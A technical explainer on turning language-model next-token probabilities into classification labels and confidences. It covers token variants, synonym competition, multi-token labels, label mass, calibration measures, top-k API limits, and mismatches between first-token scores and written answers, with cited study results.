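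The study used compressed 4-bit versions of the models and tested the largest ones on only 5 per cent of the questions. More importantly, Phi-3 could not have scored zero because of its format under the restricted choice, which always returns a permitted label. Results from probability scoring suggest a much smaller effect. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of how tokenization affects multiple-choice scores, used probability scoring with the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU. The model scored 61.5 or 63.9 with letters, depending on how the researchers handled a space, and 62.2 with numbers. In Lim and Lim's test, an 8B Llama model scored 29.1 with letters and 65.4 with numbers.

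Numbers may still have a small advantage. *Lost in Space* (2025) tested four model families on four benchmarks, with output restricted to permitted formats, and all four families were most accurate with numbers. The differences between formats were largest for small models.

For a task like the film review, the class names are probably the best first choice because the model doesn't have to judge a statement or use a key. But the names must also work as one-token answers, and the evaluator can't tell from their spelling whether they do.

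### One word, several tokens

The evaluator scores vocabulary entries, and a common word usually has more than one. In the vocabulary of Llama 3.1, "D" is token 35 and "D" with a space in front is token 423. An older help page from OpenAI lists token 2435 for "time" and token 640 for the same word after a space. Capital letters add more entries. A code snippet by urigoren (2023) for getting yes-or-no answers from an OpenAI model includes six token numbers for yes and six for no.

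Some words have no entry of their own in the model's vocabulary. A user in the forum thread *Feedback on OpenAI API Documentation* gives the example of "brave", which splits into "br" and "ave". *TabSHAP* (2026), which presents a method for explaining a language model's classifications, notes that yes can appear as "Yes", as "yes" with a leading space, or as two pieces, "ye" and "s".

Choosing the wrong token rarely produces an obviously bad result. *Mind the Gap* tested 15 models on MMLU with plain prompts that ended in "Answer:", either adding a space to the prompt and scoring the bare letter, or omitting it and scoring the letter with its leading space. All 15 models did better the second way, by between 0.1 and 2.5 points. A likely reason is that tokenizers normally join the space to the letter, so a lone space before an answer is unusual in training text. The gains were small but changed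 which model came first, from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct with the bare letter to Qwen 2.5 72B with the spaced one. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, the Qwen model gained more than 11 points.

This result doesn't apply at the start of a chat reply, where the label naturally comes without a leading space, but it should apply after a prefill such as "The answer is". Number labels didn't have this problem in these tests because the tokenizer made the space and the digit separate tokens.

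#### What to check before scoring

The evaluator should check that the tested model's tokenizer encodes every label as exactly one token. For OpenAI models, the function encode_single_token does this. According to OpenAI, it raises a KeyError if the text isn't a single token. A label that is one token for one model may be several for another, so a comparison of models needs the check for every tokenizer. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) did this for its labels, U for unsafe and S for safe.

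Labels with several tokens need another check, because two of them may start with the same token. Cook and Song describe a five-class sentiment task with the labels "very positive" and "very negative". In Gemma 4's vocabulary, both start with the token "very". An evaluator who scores only the first token gives both labels the same score and can't tell the best reviews from the worst.

It also helps to print the ten most probable tokens at the final position for a few items. This shows which spelling the model uses, and whether it is about to write a label at all.

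#### Adding up the variants

If a label has several one-token spellings, the evaluator can add their probabilities. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) did this for the labels HIGH and LOW. Each family contained the word in capitals, with an initial capital and in lower case, each with and without a leading space. Write V(c) for the family of class c. The score is then

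q(c) = Σ p(t | x), where the sum runs over the tokens t in V(c),

and the class with the larger sum is the prediction. In that study, the two families together held at least 0.98 of the probability in every run, so almost nothing was left for other replies. Chen and colleagues similarly added "Yes" and "No" to the lower-case forms. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, added up four forms of each colour name.

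Adding the probabilities of a word's capitalized and lower-case forms can change the label. In the film-review example, "Yes" had a probability of 0.06 and "No" had 0.09. If "yes" had another 0.04 and "no" had 0, the total for yes would be 0.10 and the review would count as positive.

The evaluator has to add the probabilities of a label's variants, not their logits, because only the probabilities sum to the chance that the model produces any one of them. Every class should include the same kinds of variant. Some variants can also begin ordinary sentences, as "A" does in "A mixed review" and the Roman numeral "I" does in "I think". Scoring such a token, alone or with other variants, also counts sentences that don't contain an answer.

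### When synonyms share the probability

Adding variants works because the spellings of a word form a short list, but a class can also have synonyms. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) shows that a model can spread its probability over several expressions for the same thing. In one example, the model has to choose what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option on the list, but the model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't on the list. A wrong option with a common name, such as "puddle", can then score higher than "whirlpool bath".

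The same can happen with class names. Suppose an evaluator wants to sort news articles into film and sport, and the prompt asks for the topic without naming the two classes. These invented probabilities are for an article about a film festival:

| Next word | After the article | In a neutral context |
|---|---|---|
| movies | 0.25 | not needed |
| film | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| cinema | 0.17 | not needed |
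| sport | 0.24 | 0.06 |

The three words for film add up to 0.60, but the verbalizer contains only "film", which loses to "sport" by 0.18 to 0.24. Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by dividing each label's probability by its probability in a neutral context x₀:

score(c) = p(v(c) | x) / p(v(c) | x₀)

The neutral context is usually the end of the prompt without the item, such as "the answer is:". The logarithm of this ratio is called domain conditional pointwise mutual information. In the example, "film" gets 0.18 / 0.02 = 9 and "sport" gets 0.24 / 0.06 = 4, so the article is correctly classified as "film".

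The correction doesn't use the probabilities of "movies" or "cinema". It works here because "film" is also rare in the neutral context. If the probability of "film" there were 0.05, its score would be 3.6 and "sport" would win again. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) points out that, in general, the ratio is not guaranteed to pick the same answer as a sum over all synonyms. That sum can rarely be calculated, because nobody has a complete list of synonyms.

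#### Does the correction help?

Holtzman and colleagues tested the division on 16 sets of questions and found that it gave the best or joint-best score on most of them for every size of GPT-2 and GPT-3. On SST-2, a set of positive and negative film reviews, it raised the accuracy of the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 54.5 to 80.0 per cent. But this gain may have little to do with synonyms. With two fixed labels and one neutral context, the division shifts the log-odds margin by the same amount for every review, so it also removes a constant lean towards one label.

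Holtzman and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of synonyms with COPA, a test in which the model picks the more plausible cause or effect of an event. In a reversed version, each option became the context and the model scored the same sentence after each one, so different wordings no longer competed for probability. They conclude that this competition was the main reason plain probability did poorly, but their figures support this only weakly. Compared with the original version, plain probability did better in the reversed one for four of the eight models, worse for three and equally well for one. The largest model's accuracy fell from 85.2 to 83.6 per cent.

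Wiegreffe and colleagues found a way to tell when synonyms can't change which label wins. If the probability outside the labels is smaller than the gap between the two best labels, the second-best label would still lose even if it received all of that probability. With 0.55 for "whirlpool bath" and 0.35 for "puddle", only 0.10 is left and the gap is 0.20, so synonyms can't change the answer. In the film review example, 0.85 is outside the labels and the gap is 0.03, so synonyms could change the answer.

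Naming the options in the prompt makes the condition much easier to meet. In Wiegreffe and colleagues' experiments on MMLU, this raised the average label mass from 0 to about 67 per cent, even when they left out the question. Accuracy didn't always rise, and for some base models it fell. For the two strongest instruction-tuned models, FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, listing the options was crucial, and Holtzman's correction generally lowered accuracy. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore advise listing the options for instruction-tuned models and leaving out the correction. These models are old, but the advice makes sense for chat models too, because a model should be unlikely to write "cinema" when the prompt includes "Reply with film or sport".

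### Labels longer than one token

Some class names can't be reduced to one token without losing their meaning. The evaluator can then score the whole label, feeding in its tokens one after another. For a label y with tokens t₁ to tₙ, the total log-likelihood is

total(y) = Σ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁), where i runs from 1 to n,

which is the logarithm of the probability that the model writes this exact sequence. The length-normalised score is total(y) / n, the average per token.

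The total cannot rise as a label gets longer, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than one. The average can favour long labels, because the rest of a long label is often easy to predict after its first words, and these easy tokens pull the average up. The next table compares the one-token label "sport" with "science and technology", counted as three tokens, for two invented articles. The probabilities for "sport" are the same in both.

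| Label | Token probabilities | Whole label | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sport | 0.20 | 0.20 | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| science and technology, first article | 0.30, 0.50, 0.90 | 0.135 | −2.00 | −0.67 |
| science and technology, second article | 0.05, 0.95, 0.98 | 0.047 | −3.07 | −1.02 |

For the first article, the model is more likely to start with "science" than with "sport", but the total favours "sport" because "science" could be followed by something other than "and technology". For the second article, the average favours "science and technology", although the model is more than four times as likely to write "sport".

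In experiments, too, neither the average nor the total is consistently better. With the largest GPT-3 model, Holtzman and colleagues got 77.2 per cent on HellaSwag with the average and 57.6 with the total. On TREC, which involves classifying questions by type, they got 25.4 per cent with the average and 47.2 with the total.

Cook and Song also tried a milder penalty that Google had developed for machine translation. It divides the total by ((5 + n) / 6) to the power 0.6. For three tokens, the divisor is about 1.19 instead of 3. With this penalty, both articles in the table would get the label "sport".

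They propose scoring only the tokens at which the permitted labels diverge. "Sport" and "science and technology" differ at the first token, and the two tokens after "science" are forced, so they no longer count. The comparison is therefore 0.30 with 0.20 for the first article and 0.05 with 0.20 for the second. If "science fiction" were also a class, the second token would count as well. This rule also cut the number of decoding steps by 88 to 96 per cent on the three datasets with the most classes.

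With plain-text labels, Cook and Song's average accuracy was 0.723 under every one of these rules. The results differed when the model had to give the label inside JSON, a structured data format. Accuracy was then 0.713 with the total, 0.681 with the average over all tokens, and 0.715 with the average over the diverging tokens alone. This fits the idea that forced tokens distort the average.

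## Turning next-token probabilities into a label and a confidence

The probabilities of the label tokens rarely add up to one, and many evaluators rescale them so that they do. In the film-review example, 0.06 for "Yes" and 0.09 for "No" become 0.40 and 0.60, and the evaluator reports a negative review with a confidence of 60 per cent. Rescaling doesn't change the label, but the confidence is now the probability of "No" given that the next token is either "Yes" or "No".

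### Why ignoring the other tokens can't change the label

To restrict the choice, a program usually masks the rest of the vocabulary. It sets the logit of every other token to minus infinity, which makes that token's exponential zero, and applies softmax to what remains. The rescaled score of class c is then

q(c | x) = exp z(v(c)) / Σ exp z(v(k)), where k runs over the classes in C.

Dividing the top and bottom of this fraction by the sum of exponentials over the whole vocabulary gives the same score in terms of ordinary next-token probabilities:

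q(c | x) = p(v(c) | x) / M(x), where M(x) = Σ p(v(k) | x).

M(x) is the label mass, the total probability of all the label tokens. Masking divides every label's probability by the same M(x), so the ratio between any two labels stays the same, and so does the winner. With two classes, the rescaled score depends only on the log-odds margin m = z(Yes) − z(No):

q(Yes | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)).

For the film review, m is about −0.41, which gives 0.40 for "Yes" and 0.60 for "No". The 0.60 is the conditional probability that the reply begins with "No", given that it begins with one of the two labels. The label mass is 0.15, so a reply begins with either label only 15 per cent of the time.

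Very different distributions can produce the same rescaled scores, as these invented cases show:

| p(Yes) | p(No) | Label mass | q(Yes) | q(No) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.0004 | 0.0006 | 0.001 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

In the first row, the model would probably begin its reply with one of the labels, but in the last row it would do so only about once in a thousand replies.

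### Why the label mass is worth logging

A low label mass means the model was unlikely to begin its answer with any of the labels. The model may tend to answer in full sentences, which is harmless, or there may be a mistake in the template or the choice of tokens. Recording the label mass doesn't require running the model again, but an evaluator who saves only the rescaled scores can't recover it later.

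*Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) is an example of careful logging. The researchers had seven models play economic games in which the answer was a number from 0 to 30, and read the five most probable tokens at each position. For every combination of model and prompt, they added up the probability of the valid answers. If the total was below 0.90, they flagged the combination and left it out of any analysis that needed the whole distribution.

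A suitable threshold depends on the task, and a low label mass doesn't prove that the label is wrong. Even when "Yes" and "No" are both improbable, the more probable of the two may still be informative, and the evaluator can check it against what the model would have written. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that a high label mass doesn't guarantee a correct label.

Lovering and colleagues measured how much probability models assigned to the words that could answer a question, such as the two colours named in it. Chat models have an advantage here, because the tuned version assigned these words more probability than the base version in nearly every comparison. The exceptions were Llama-3.1-8B and Yi-1.5-34B, on one type of question.

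#### How concentrated the first token is

Tuning can also concentrate the probability on a first token that isn't a label. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, measured the probabilities of the first meaningful token in replies to GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. In the tuned version of Gemma 4 31B, the most probable token had an average probability of 0.995, and the twentieth most probable had about 0.0000003. The base version spread its probability much more widely. The average for the most probable token was lower in other tuned models, at 0.974 for Qwen3.6-27B, 0.773 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.653 for Qwen2.5-7B.

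If a model gives 0.995 to "The", at most 0.005 is left for all the labels. The label mass and the confidence are both almost one if it gives 0.995 to "Yes" instead. We should expect the label mass of such a model to be close to zero on some prompts and close to one on others, so an average over all items can hide the prompts where it is close to zero. But Kim and No used maths problems, where replies open with words like "First" or "Let", so their figures don't measure how often Gemma would start with a label when the prompt asks for one word.

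Kim and No also forced the model to start with each of its twenty most probable tokens and let it finish the reply. Tuned Gemma solved 96.66 per cent of the problems when it started with the most probable token and 96.63 per cent when it started with the twentieth. For the base version, accuracy fell from 70.01 to 55.30 per cent. So in a tuned model, a reply with an improbable first token can be about as accurate. This is only mildly reassuring for one-token classification, where a first token such as "Yes" is already the answer, because a reply that starts with "Let" can still reach any answer.

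### Measuring whether the confidence is right

Confidence calibration is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives its chosen label a probability of 0.60 on each of a hundred reviews, about sixty of those labels should be correct. A single review can't show whether 0.60 was accurate.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, groups the items into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

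ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|,

where b runs over the bins, n_b is the number of items in bin b and N is the number of items overall. The Brier score needs no bins. For two classes, it is the average of (q − y)², where q is the confidence in the chosen label and y is 1 if that label is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better for both measures.

Suppose a model has labelled ten reviews, five with a confidence of 0.9 and five with 0.6:

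| Confidence | Reviews | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 = 1.65 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36 = 1.20 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15, and the Brier score is 2.85 / 10 = 0.285. If the evaluator replaces every 0.9 with 0.6, the ECE drops to zero and the Brier score to 0.24. The labels stay the same, but the scores no longer indicate which labels are more likely to be right. A lower ECE is therefore weak evidence that a method has extracted more information from the model.

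#### Raw or rescaled confidence

The ECE also depends on whether the evaluator uses the chosen label's raw probability (0.09 for the film review) or its rescaled one (0.60). *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) reports both versions of ECE for five small chat models on five datasets with five prompts each. The two differed by 0.149 on average. The largest difference was for Mistral-7B with one of the prompts on SST-2 film reviews, where the ECE was 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 with rescaled ones. Mistral probably gave the labels very little probability there but usually ranked the right one first, so its raw confidence was far below its accuracy.

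Part of the average difference comes from the scoring, because Karmakar and Chatterjee used one rule to find the model's answer and another to mark it. With a single rule, the average difference was 0.114 and the median was 0.017, so the choice makes a large difference for only a few combinations. They recommend the rescaled version and ask evaluators to state which version they used. That seems right for a classifier, since the probability of "The" doesn't measure doubt about whether a review is positive, but evaluators should also report the label mass.

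Rescaled confidence can still be much too high. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma-3-4B answered 15.7 per cent of the questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.497. Asking the models to state their confidence in words was worse on that test, where the five models' stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. Neither method was consistently better on the easier datasets.

Badly calibrated scores can still contain useful information. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, had three models rate answers to questions about images from 1 to 5. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave one rating a probability above 0.99 in 83 per cent of cases, yet it matched the human rating only 32.1 per cent of the time. The researchers then used some of the human ratings to learn to turn each model's five log-probabilities into a range that should contain the human rating 90 per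 cent of the time. Gemini's ranges were the narrowest, averaging 2.85 points, against 3.05 and 3.13 for the other two models. That is still wide on a scale that spans four points, but the small probabilities of the losing ratings evidently contained useful information.

### Do discarded synonyms cause overconfidence?

Badhe and colleagues argue that masking itself makes zero-shot classifiers overconfident. In their example, a model would call a text "thrilling" but has to choose between Joy and Sadness. Masking discards the probability of "thrilling", although the word is evidence for Joy. They call this discarded evidence the silent vote.

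Their remedy, Semantic Softmax, lets similar words count towards a label. It takes the K most probable tokens and compares each one's output embedding, the vector that represents the token in the output head, with that of each label. The weight of token v for label l is

w(v, l) = max(0, cos(v, l) − τ),

where cos is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, and τ is a threshold. The score of a label is

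P(l | x) = Σ p(v | x) w(v, l) / Σ Σ p(v | x) w(v, l′),

where v runs over the K tokens and l′ over the labels. Badhe and colleagues used K = 50 and τ = 0.8. A label token then has a weight of 0.2 for its own label, a word with a similarity of 0.9 has a weight of 0.1, and anything below 0.8 counts for nothing.

The tests used two small models, Qwen-3-1.7B and Phi-4-mini, and two datasets. GoEmotions consists of Reddit comments in 28 emotion categories, and the subset of Civil Comments contains comments whose toxicity human raters disagreed about. For Qwen, the ECE fell from 0.574 to 0.069 on GoEmotions and from 0.482 to 0.108 on Civil Comments. For Phi, it fell from 0.395 to 0.092 on Civil Comments. The other measures improved too. In the table, the first figure is for ordinary masking and the second for Semantic Softmax. AUROC here is presumably the chance that a comment in a class scores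 higher for that class than a comment outside it.

| Model and dataset | Brier score | AUROC | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GoEmotions | 0.842 → 0.591 | 0.712 → 0.763 | 0.229 → 0.267 |
| Qwen, Civil Comments | 0.571 → 0.517 | 0.784 → 0.882 | 0.412 → 0.451 |
| Phi, GoEmotions | 0.795 → 0.588 | 0.744 → 0.756 | 0.236 → 0.253 |
| Phi, Civil Comments | 0.542 → 0.498 | 0.812 → 0.835 | 0.421 → 0.451 |

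These are large gains in calibration, but the explanation is less convincing. If Joy is already winning, counting "thrilling" towards it raises the model's confidence in Joy. With probabilities of 0.30 for Joy and 0.10 for Sadness, masking gives Joy 0.75. Adding 0.20 for "thrilling" at full weight raises that to 0.83. Including synonyms makes the scores less extreme only if they add proportionally more probability to the losing label, and there is no obvious reason to expect that they usually would.

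Unlike rescaling, Semantic Softmax can change the predicted label, which may be why F1 improved. Suppose again that lower-case "yes" has a probability of 0.04 in the film-review example, and a similarity of 0.98 to "Yes". The score for Yes is then 0.06 × 0.2 + 0.04 × 0.18 = 0.0192 and the score for No is 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.018, so the review counts as positive.

#### When opposites look similar

The method assumes that words with similar embeddings support the same label. *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (2026) describes the well-known problem that opposites such as "hot" and "cold" often have high cosine similarity because they belong to the same subject.

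This could improve calibration without any synonyms. Suppose "Yes" and "No" have a similarity of 0.85, so each adds to the other's score with a weight of 0.05. In the film-review example, Yes gets 0.06 × 0.2 + 0.09 × 0.05 = 0.0165 and No gets 0.09 × 0.2 + 0.06 × 0.05 = 0.021. After rescaling, the confidence in No is 0.56 instead of 0.60. With two labels, this overlap always moves the scores towards one half, which lowers the ECE of an overconfident model even though it adds no information. But it can't explain the higher AUROC on Civil Comments, because it leaves the order of the comments unchanged.

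Other studies suggest that cosine similarity is a poor way to separate synonyms from opposites. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) compared pairs of synonyms, opposites and random words at several layers and found that similarity didn't reliably indicate how the words were related. The models did represent the difference, but the researchers needed a separate probe to find it. In *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025), replacing a word in a sentence with its opposite didn't move the embeddings as far apart as the researchers expected, for any model. They suspect this was because the sentences shared many words, so the result is weaker evidence about single tokens.

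Raising the similarity threshold may not keep opposites out. Tosun and Ezerceli (2026), who built a very large collection of Turkish synonyms in *Beyond Cosine Similarity*, report that it often failed to do so. They trained a separate classifier to distinguish the relations between words. None of these studies tested the output embeddings of the two models in *The Silent Vote*, so they show that the risk is plausible but don't establish that it explains the results.

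Badhe and colleagues' test of thresholds raises another doubt. With K = 50, the ECE was 0.1145 at τ = 0.80 and about 0.184 at 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. The ECE probably levels off because hardly any tokens except the labels pass the filter at 0.85. If so, the method should give almost the same scores as ordinary masking at those thresholds. But the F1 scores suggest that this test used Civil Comments, where masking had an ECE of 0.482 or 0.395 in the main results. Some of the reported improvement therefore seems to come from something else, perhaps a difference between the two set-ups. They also chose 0.80 because it gave the lowest ECE, which takes labelled data to measure.

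Semantic Softmax wouldn't help much with the low label mass in the film-review example, because "The" and "This" aren't synonyms of either label. When the prompt names the permitted answers, sentence openings like these probably cause low label mass in chat models more often than synonyms do.

### When an interface returns only the top few tokens

Commercial APIs usually return only a small part of the next-token distribution, if any. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked OpenRouter, a gateway to models from more than 60 providers, and found that 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach returned log-probabilities, for between 5 and 20 tokens.

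If only one of two labels is on the returned list, the evaluator still knows which is more probable, because every omitted token is at most as probable as the last one listed. But the evaluator can't calculate the margin between the labels, and so can't compute a confidence or shift the decision threshold later. If both labels are missing, the evaluator has no basis for choosing between them. Missing labels also make the label mass incomplete, so a low total can mean either that the model was going to write something else or that some labels fell just below the cutoff.

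When a label is missing from the list of most probable tokens, researchers fill in its probability in different ways. *MoVa* (2025), which classifies texts by the moral values they express, gives the returned label a probability of 1.0 if its opposite isn't among the top 20. *Speech-Based Cognitive Screening* (2025), which detects dementia from speech transcripts, gives a missing label all the probability outside the top five. Kumar and colleagues give missing ratings a fixed value of 0.00001, and Chauvin and colleagues use the lowest value on the list.

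Suppose an interface returned only the top three tokens for the film review, "The", "This" and "No". The evaluator would see 0.55, 0.25 and 0.09, with 0.11 unaccounted for. The four rules then give very different results:

| Value given to the missing "Yes" | p(Yes) used | Label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.06 | No | 0.60 |
| None, so "No" gets everything | 0 | No | 1.00 |
| All the remaining probability | 0.11 | Yes | 0.55 |
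| Fixed small value | 0.00001 | No | 0.9999 |
| Lowest value on the list | 0.09 | tie | 0.50 |

The rule that assigns all the remaining probability to the missing answer even changes the label. It gives "Yes" 0.11, which is impossible because a token with that probability would have been on the list above "No". *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) caps the share of the remaining probability that a missing answer can receive when estimating how models would answer survey questions as people from 59 countries. A cap at the lowest returned value would rule out the impossible result in the table.

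Reporting a range is more honest. The probability of "Yes" must lie between 0 and 0.09, so the confidence in "No" lies between 0.50 and 1. With 20 tokens instead of three, the range is usually much narrower. Kumar and colleagues filled in values for fewer than 0.5 per cent of the Gemini ratings, and changing the fixed value made no measurable difference to their results. With 200 tokens, Karmakar and Chatterjee got every label for 98.0 per cent of the SST-2 reviews but only 78.6 per cent of the MMLU-Pro questions, which have more options. The missing letters had very little probability.

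Commercial interfaces can also return different log-probabilities for the same request. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks and saw the values fluctuate around an average. They attribute such changes to the other requests in the same batch and to differences in hardware and software. So even without random sampling, an item with a margin close to zero can get a different label on a second run. Averaging the log-probabilities over a few repeated requests makes sense for those items.

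## Checking the scored token against the answer the model writes

For the film review, the restricted choice is No, by 0.09 to 0.06. Suppose the evaluator lets the model write out its reply, and it begins "The review is mostly positive". The recorded answer is then wrong, even though anyone who asked the same question in a chat window would have seen the right one.

The mismatch rate measures how often this happens:

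mismatch rate = (items where the restricted choice and the written reply give different labels) / (all items).

The formula doesn't use the true classes, so an evaluator can measure the rate on unlabelled texts. A written refusal normally counts as a mismatch, because the restricted choice is always a class.

### Preambles and words with two meanings

*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways in which the first token can mislead. In what the paper calls misalignment, the most probable first token isn't a label, as with "The" in the film-review example. In misinterpretation, the first token matches a label but has a different meaning in the reply. For example, "A possible answer is C" begins with A but chooses C. Yes and No labels have the same problem, since a reply can begin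 "No doubt the reviewer enjoyed it".

A low label mass can be a sign of misalignment, but label mass can't be used to detect misinterpretation. If the model is about to write "A possible answer is C", the probability of the article "A" counts towards option A, and the label mass is high.

Generating one more token helps distinguish the answer "A" from the article "A". After an answer, the reply usually stops or continues with a full stop or a bracket, whereas the article is followed by an ordinary word. Cappelletti and colleagues used this to check replies to MMLU questions. Only 9.5 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's replies began with an option letter, and the ratio they report implies that about 42 different tokens followed those letters, when a model naming its choice would need only a few.

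### How large the mismatch was in 2024

*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, February 2024) compared first-token scores with written answers for six chat models: three sizes of Llama 2, two versions of Mistral 7B, and Mixtral 8x7B. The models answered MMLU questions and 414 survey questions about public issues from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They answered each question ten times, with the options in a different order each time. The survey options included "Refused".

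For the survey questions, they also tried four levels of instruction. They told the model to select one option in the loosest version, to give only a single letter in a stricter one, and to start its answer with a letter in the strictest. The fourth version included an example of the format, in which the answer was C.

Any error in extracting the label from a written reply can look like a mismatch between the reply and the scored token. A program that looked for an option letter followed by a full stop extracted the right label from 55 per cent of the test replies. Mistral 7B got 35 per cent right without examples and 72 per cent with four. The researchers therefore labelled 2,070 replies by hand and trained Mistral on part of them, which raised its accuracy to 99 per cent.

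On the survey questions, the mismatch rate was 66.2 per cent for the 7B version of Llama 2 and 13.3 per cent for the 70B version. Stricter instructions lowered it for every model except the newer Mistral 7B. For five of the six models, showing an example of the format produced more mismatches than the strictest instruction did. When the example used C, Llama 2 70B's most probable letter was C for about 85 per cent of the questions, compared with 32.1 per cent under the strictest instruction. Its written answers were spread much more evenly, so the example mainly affected the first token.

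These are the MMLU results with the "only a single letter" instruction, in per cent:

| Model | Mismatch rate | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4 | 41.0 | 34.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3 | 47.6 | 40.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2 | 55.6 | 53.9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1 | 52.0 | 51.2 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2 | 53.6 | 53.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0 | 66.3 | 65.9 |

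First-token scoring understated the accuracy of the two smaller Llama models by 6 to 7 points but made almost no difference for Mixtral. Scoring the first token and scoring the written answer ranked the six models in the same order, which is reassuring for a leaderboard, but the two rankings no longer matched when a later study added a seventh model, Gemma 7B.

#### Refusals

Many of the mismatches on survey questions were refusals. Llama 2 7B refused 51.4 per cent of the time, coincidentally the same as its mismatch rate on MMLU. The restricted choice could be "Refused", but a model that declines to give an opinion often begins with an apology or a disclaimer instead of that option's letter. Wang and colleagues also found a considerable number of mismatches unrelated to refusals.

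Llama 2 7B refused all the questions in one MMLU subject, moral scenarios, so its written answers scored zero there. The restricted choice still produced a letter for each question and got some right, so the written score isn't always the higher one. Someone who wants to know what the model can work out may prefer the letters, but someone who plans to use the model will care more about the refusals.

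#### Which answers are more stable?

A follow-up by several of the same researchers, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, asked whether written answers also hold up better when the question changes slightly. They added typos, swapped letters or words, and shuffled the options, then measured the entropy of the answers across repeated runs. Entropy is zero if the model always gives the same answer and rises as the answers vary. This table shows the results for shuffled options, along with MMLU accuracy and mismatch rates in per cent:

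| Model | Mismatch rate | Accuracy, written | Accuracy, first token | Entropy, written | Entropy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.8 | 50.8 | 30.2 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4 | 43.1 | 34.9 | 0.68 | 1.04 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3 | 47.6 | 40.2 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2 | 53.6 | 53.2 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Written answers were more stable than answers taken from the scored token for the three models with a high mismatch rate. There was no difference in stability for Mistral, where the two methods mostly gave the same answer.

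Some of Llama 2 7B's stability may come from its refusals, since a model that refuses a question every time is perfectly consistent. Refusals can't explain the result for Gemma, which rarely gave an answer outside the options. Gemma ranks above both Llama models in the table when judged by its written answers, but last when judged by its first token.

Gemma usually began its replies with "Answer:", so the letter came a little later, and Llama 2 always began with a space. The researchers therefore also tried reading the third token for Gemma and the second for Llama 2. This made the answers only slightly more stable, and the written answers were still better. The improvement is smaller than expected if every Gemma reply had the form "Answer: C", so the replies probably varied more than that.

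### Starting the reply for the model

An evaluator can avoid a preamble by starting the model's answer with a prefill such as "The answer is", so that a label is the natural continuation at the final position. In the film-review example, the probabilities might then be 0.56 for "Yes" and 0.36 for "No". The label mass would rise from 0.15 to 0.92, and the review would count as positive. These numbers are invented too, and a prefill isn't guaranteed to correct the label, since the model could also give 0.36 to "Yes" and 0.56 to "No".

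Cappelletti and colleagues tested this on eight chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and fourteen multiple-choice benchmarks. Their standard prefill was "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". It raised average accuracy across the benchmarks for every model, with gains that ranged from 1.8 points for Ministral-8B to 25.9 points for Gemma-2-9B. The table gives percentages for six of the models on MMLU. The first token counts as valid if the most probable token in the whole vocabulary is one of the option letters.

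| Model | Valid first token, no prefill | Valid first token, prefill | Accuracy, no prefill | Accuracy, prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5 | 99.3 | 63.1 | 68.4 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 85.9 | 97.0 | 68.9 | 69.1 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.0 | 56.4 | 45.9 | 52.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0 | 99.2 | 33.9 | 72.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 27.6 | 61.9 | 65.1 | 66.0 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.7 | 41.2 | 76.4 | 79.7 |

Both Gemma models always began with "The", like the model in the film-review example. The accuracy columns report the restricted choice, and they show that a label can be informative even when the model is unlikely to write it. Llama-3.1-8B would have begun with something other than a letter on nine questions out of ten, yet its most probable letter was right 63.1 per cent of the time. For Gemma-2-9B, the letters were almost useless without the prefill. An evaluator therefore can't tell from a low share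 of valid first tokens whether the most probable letter is informative.

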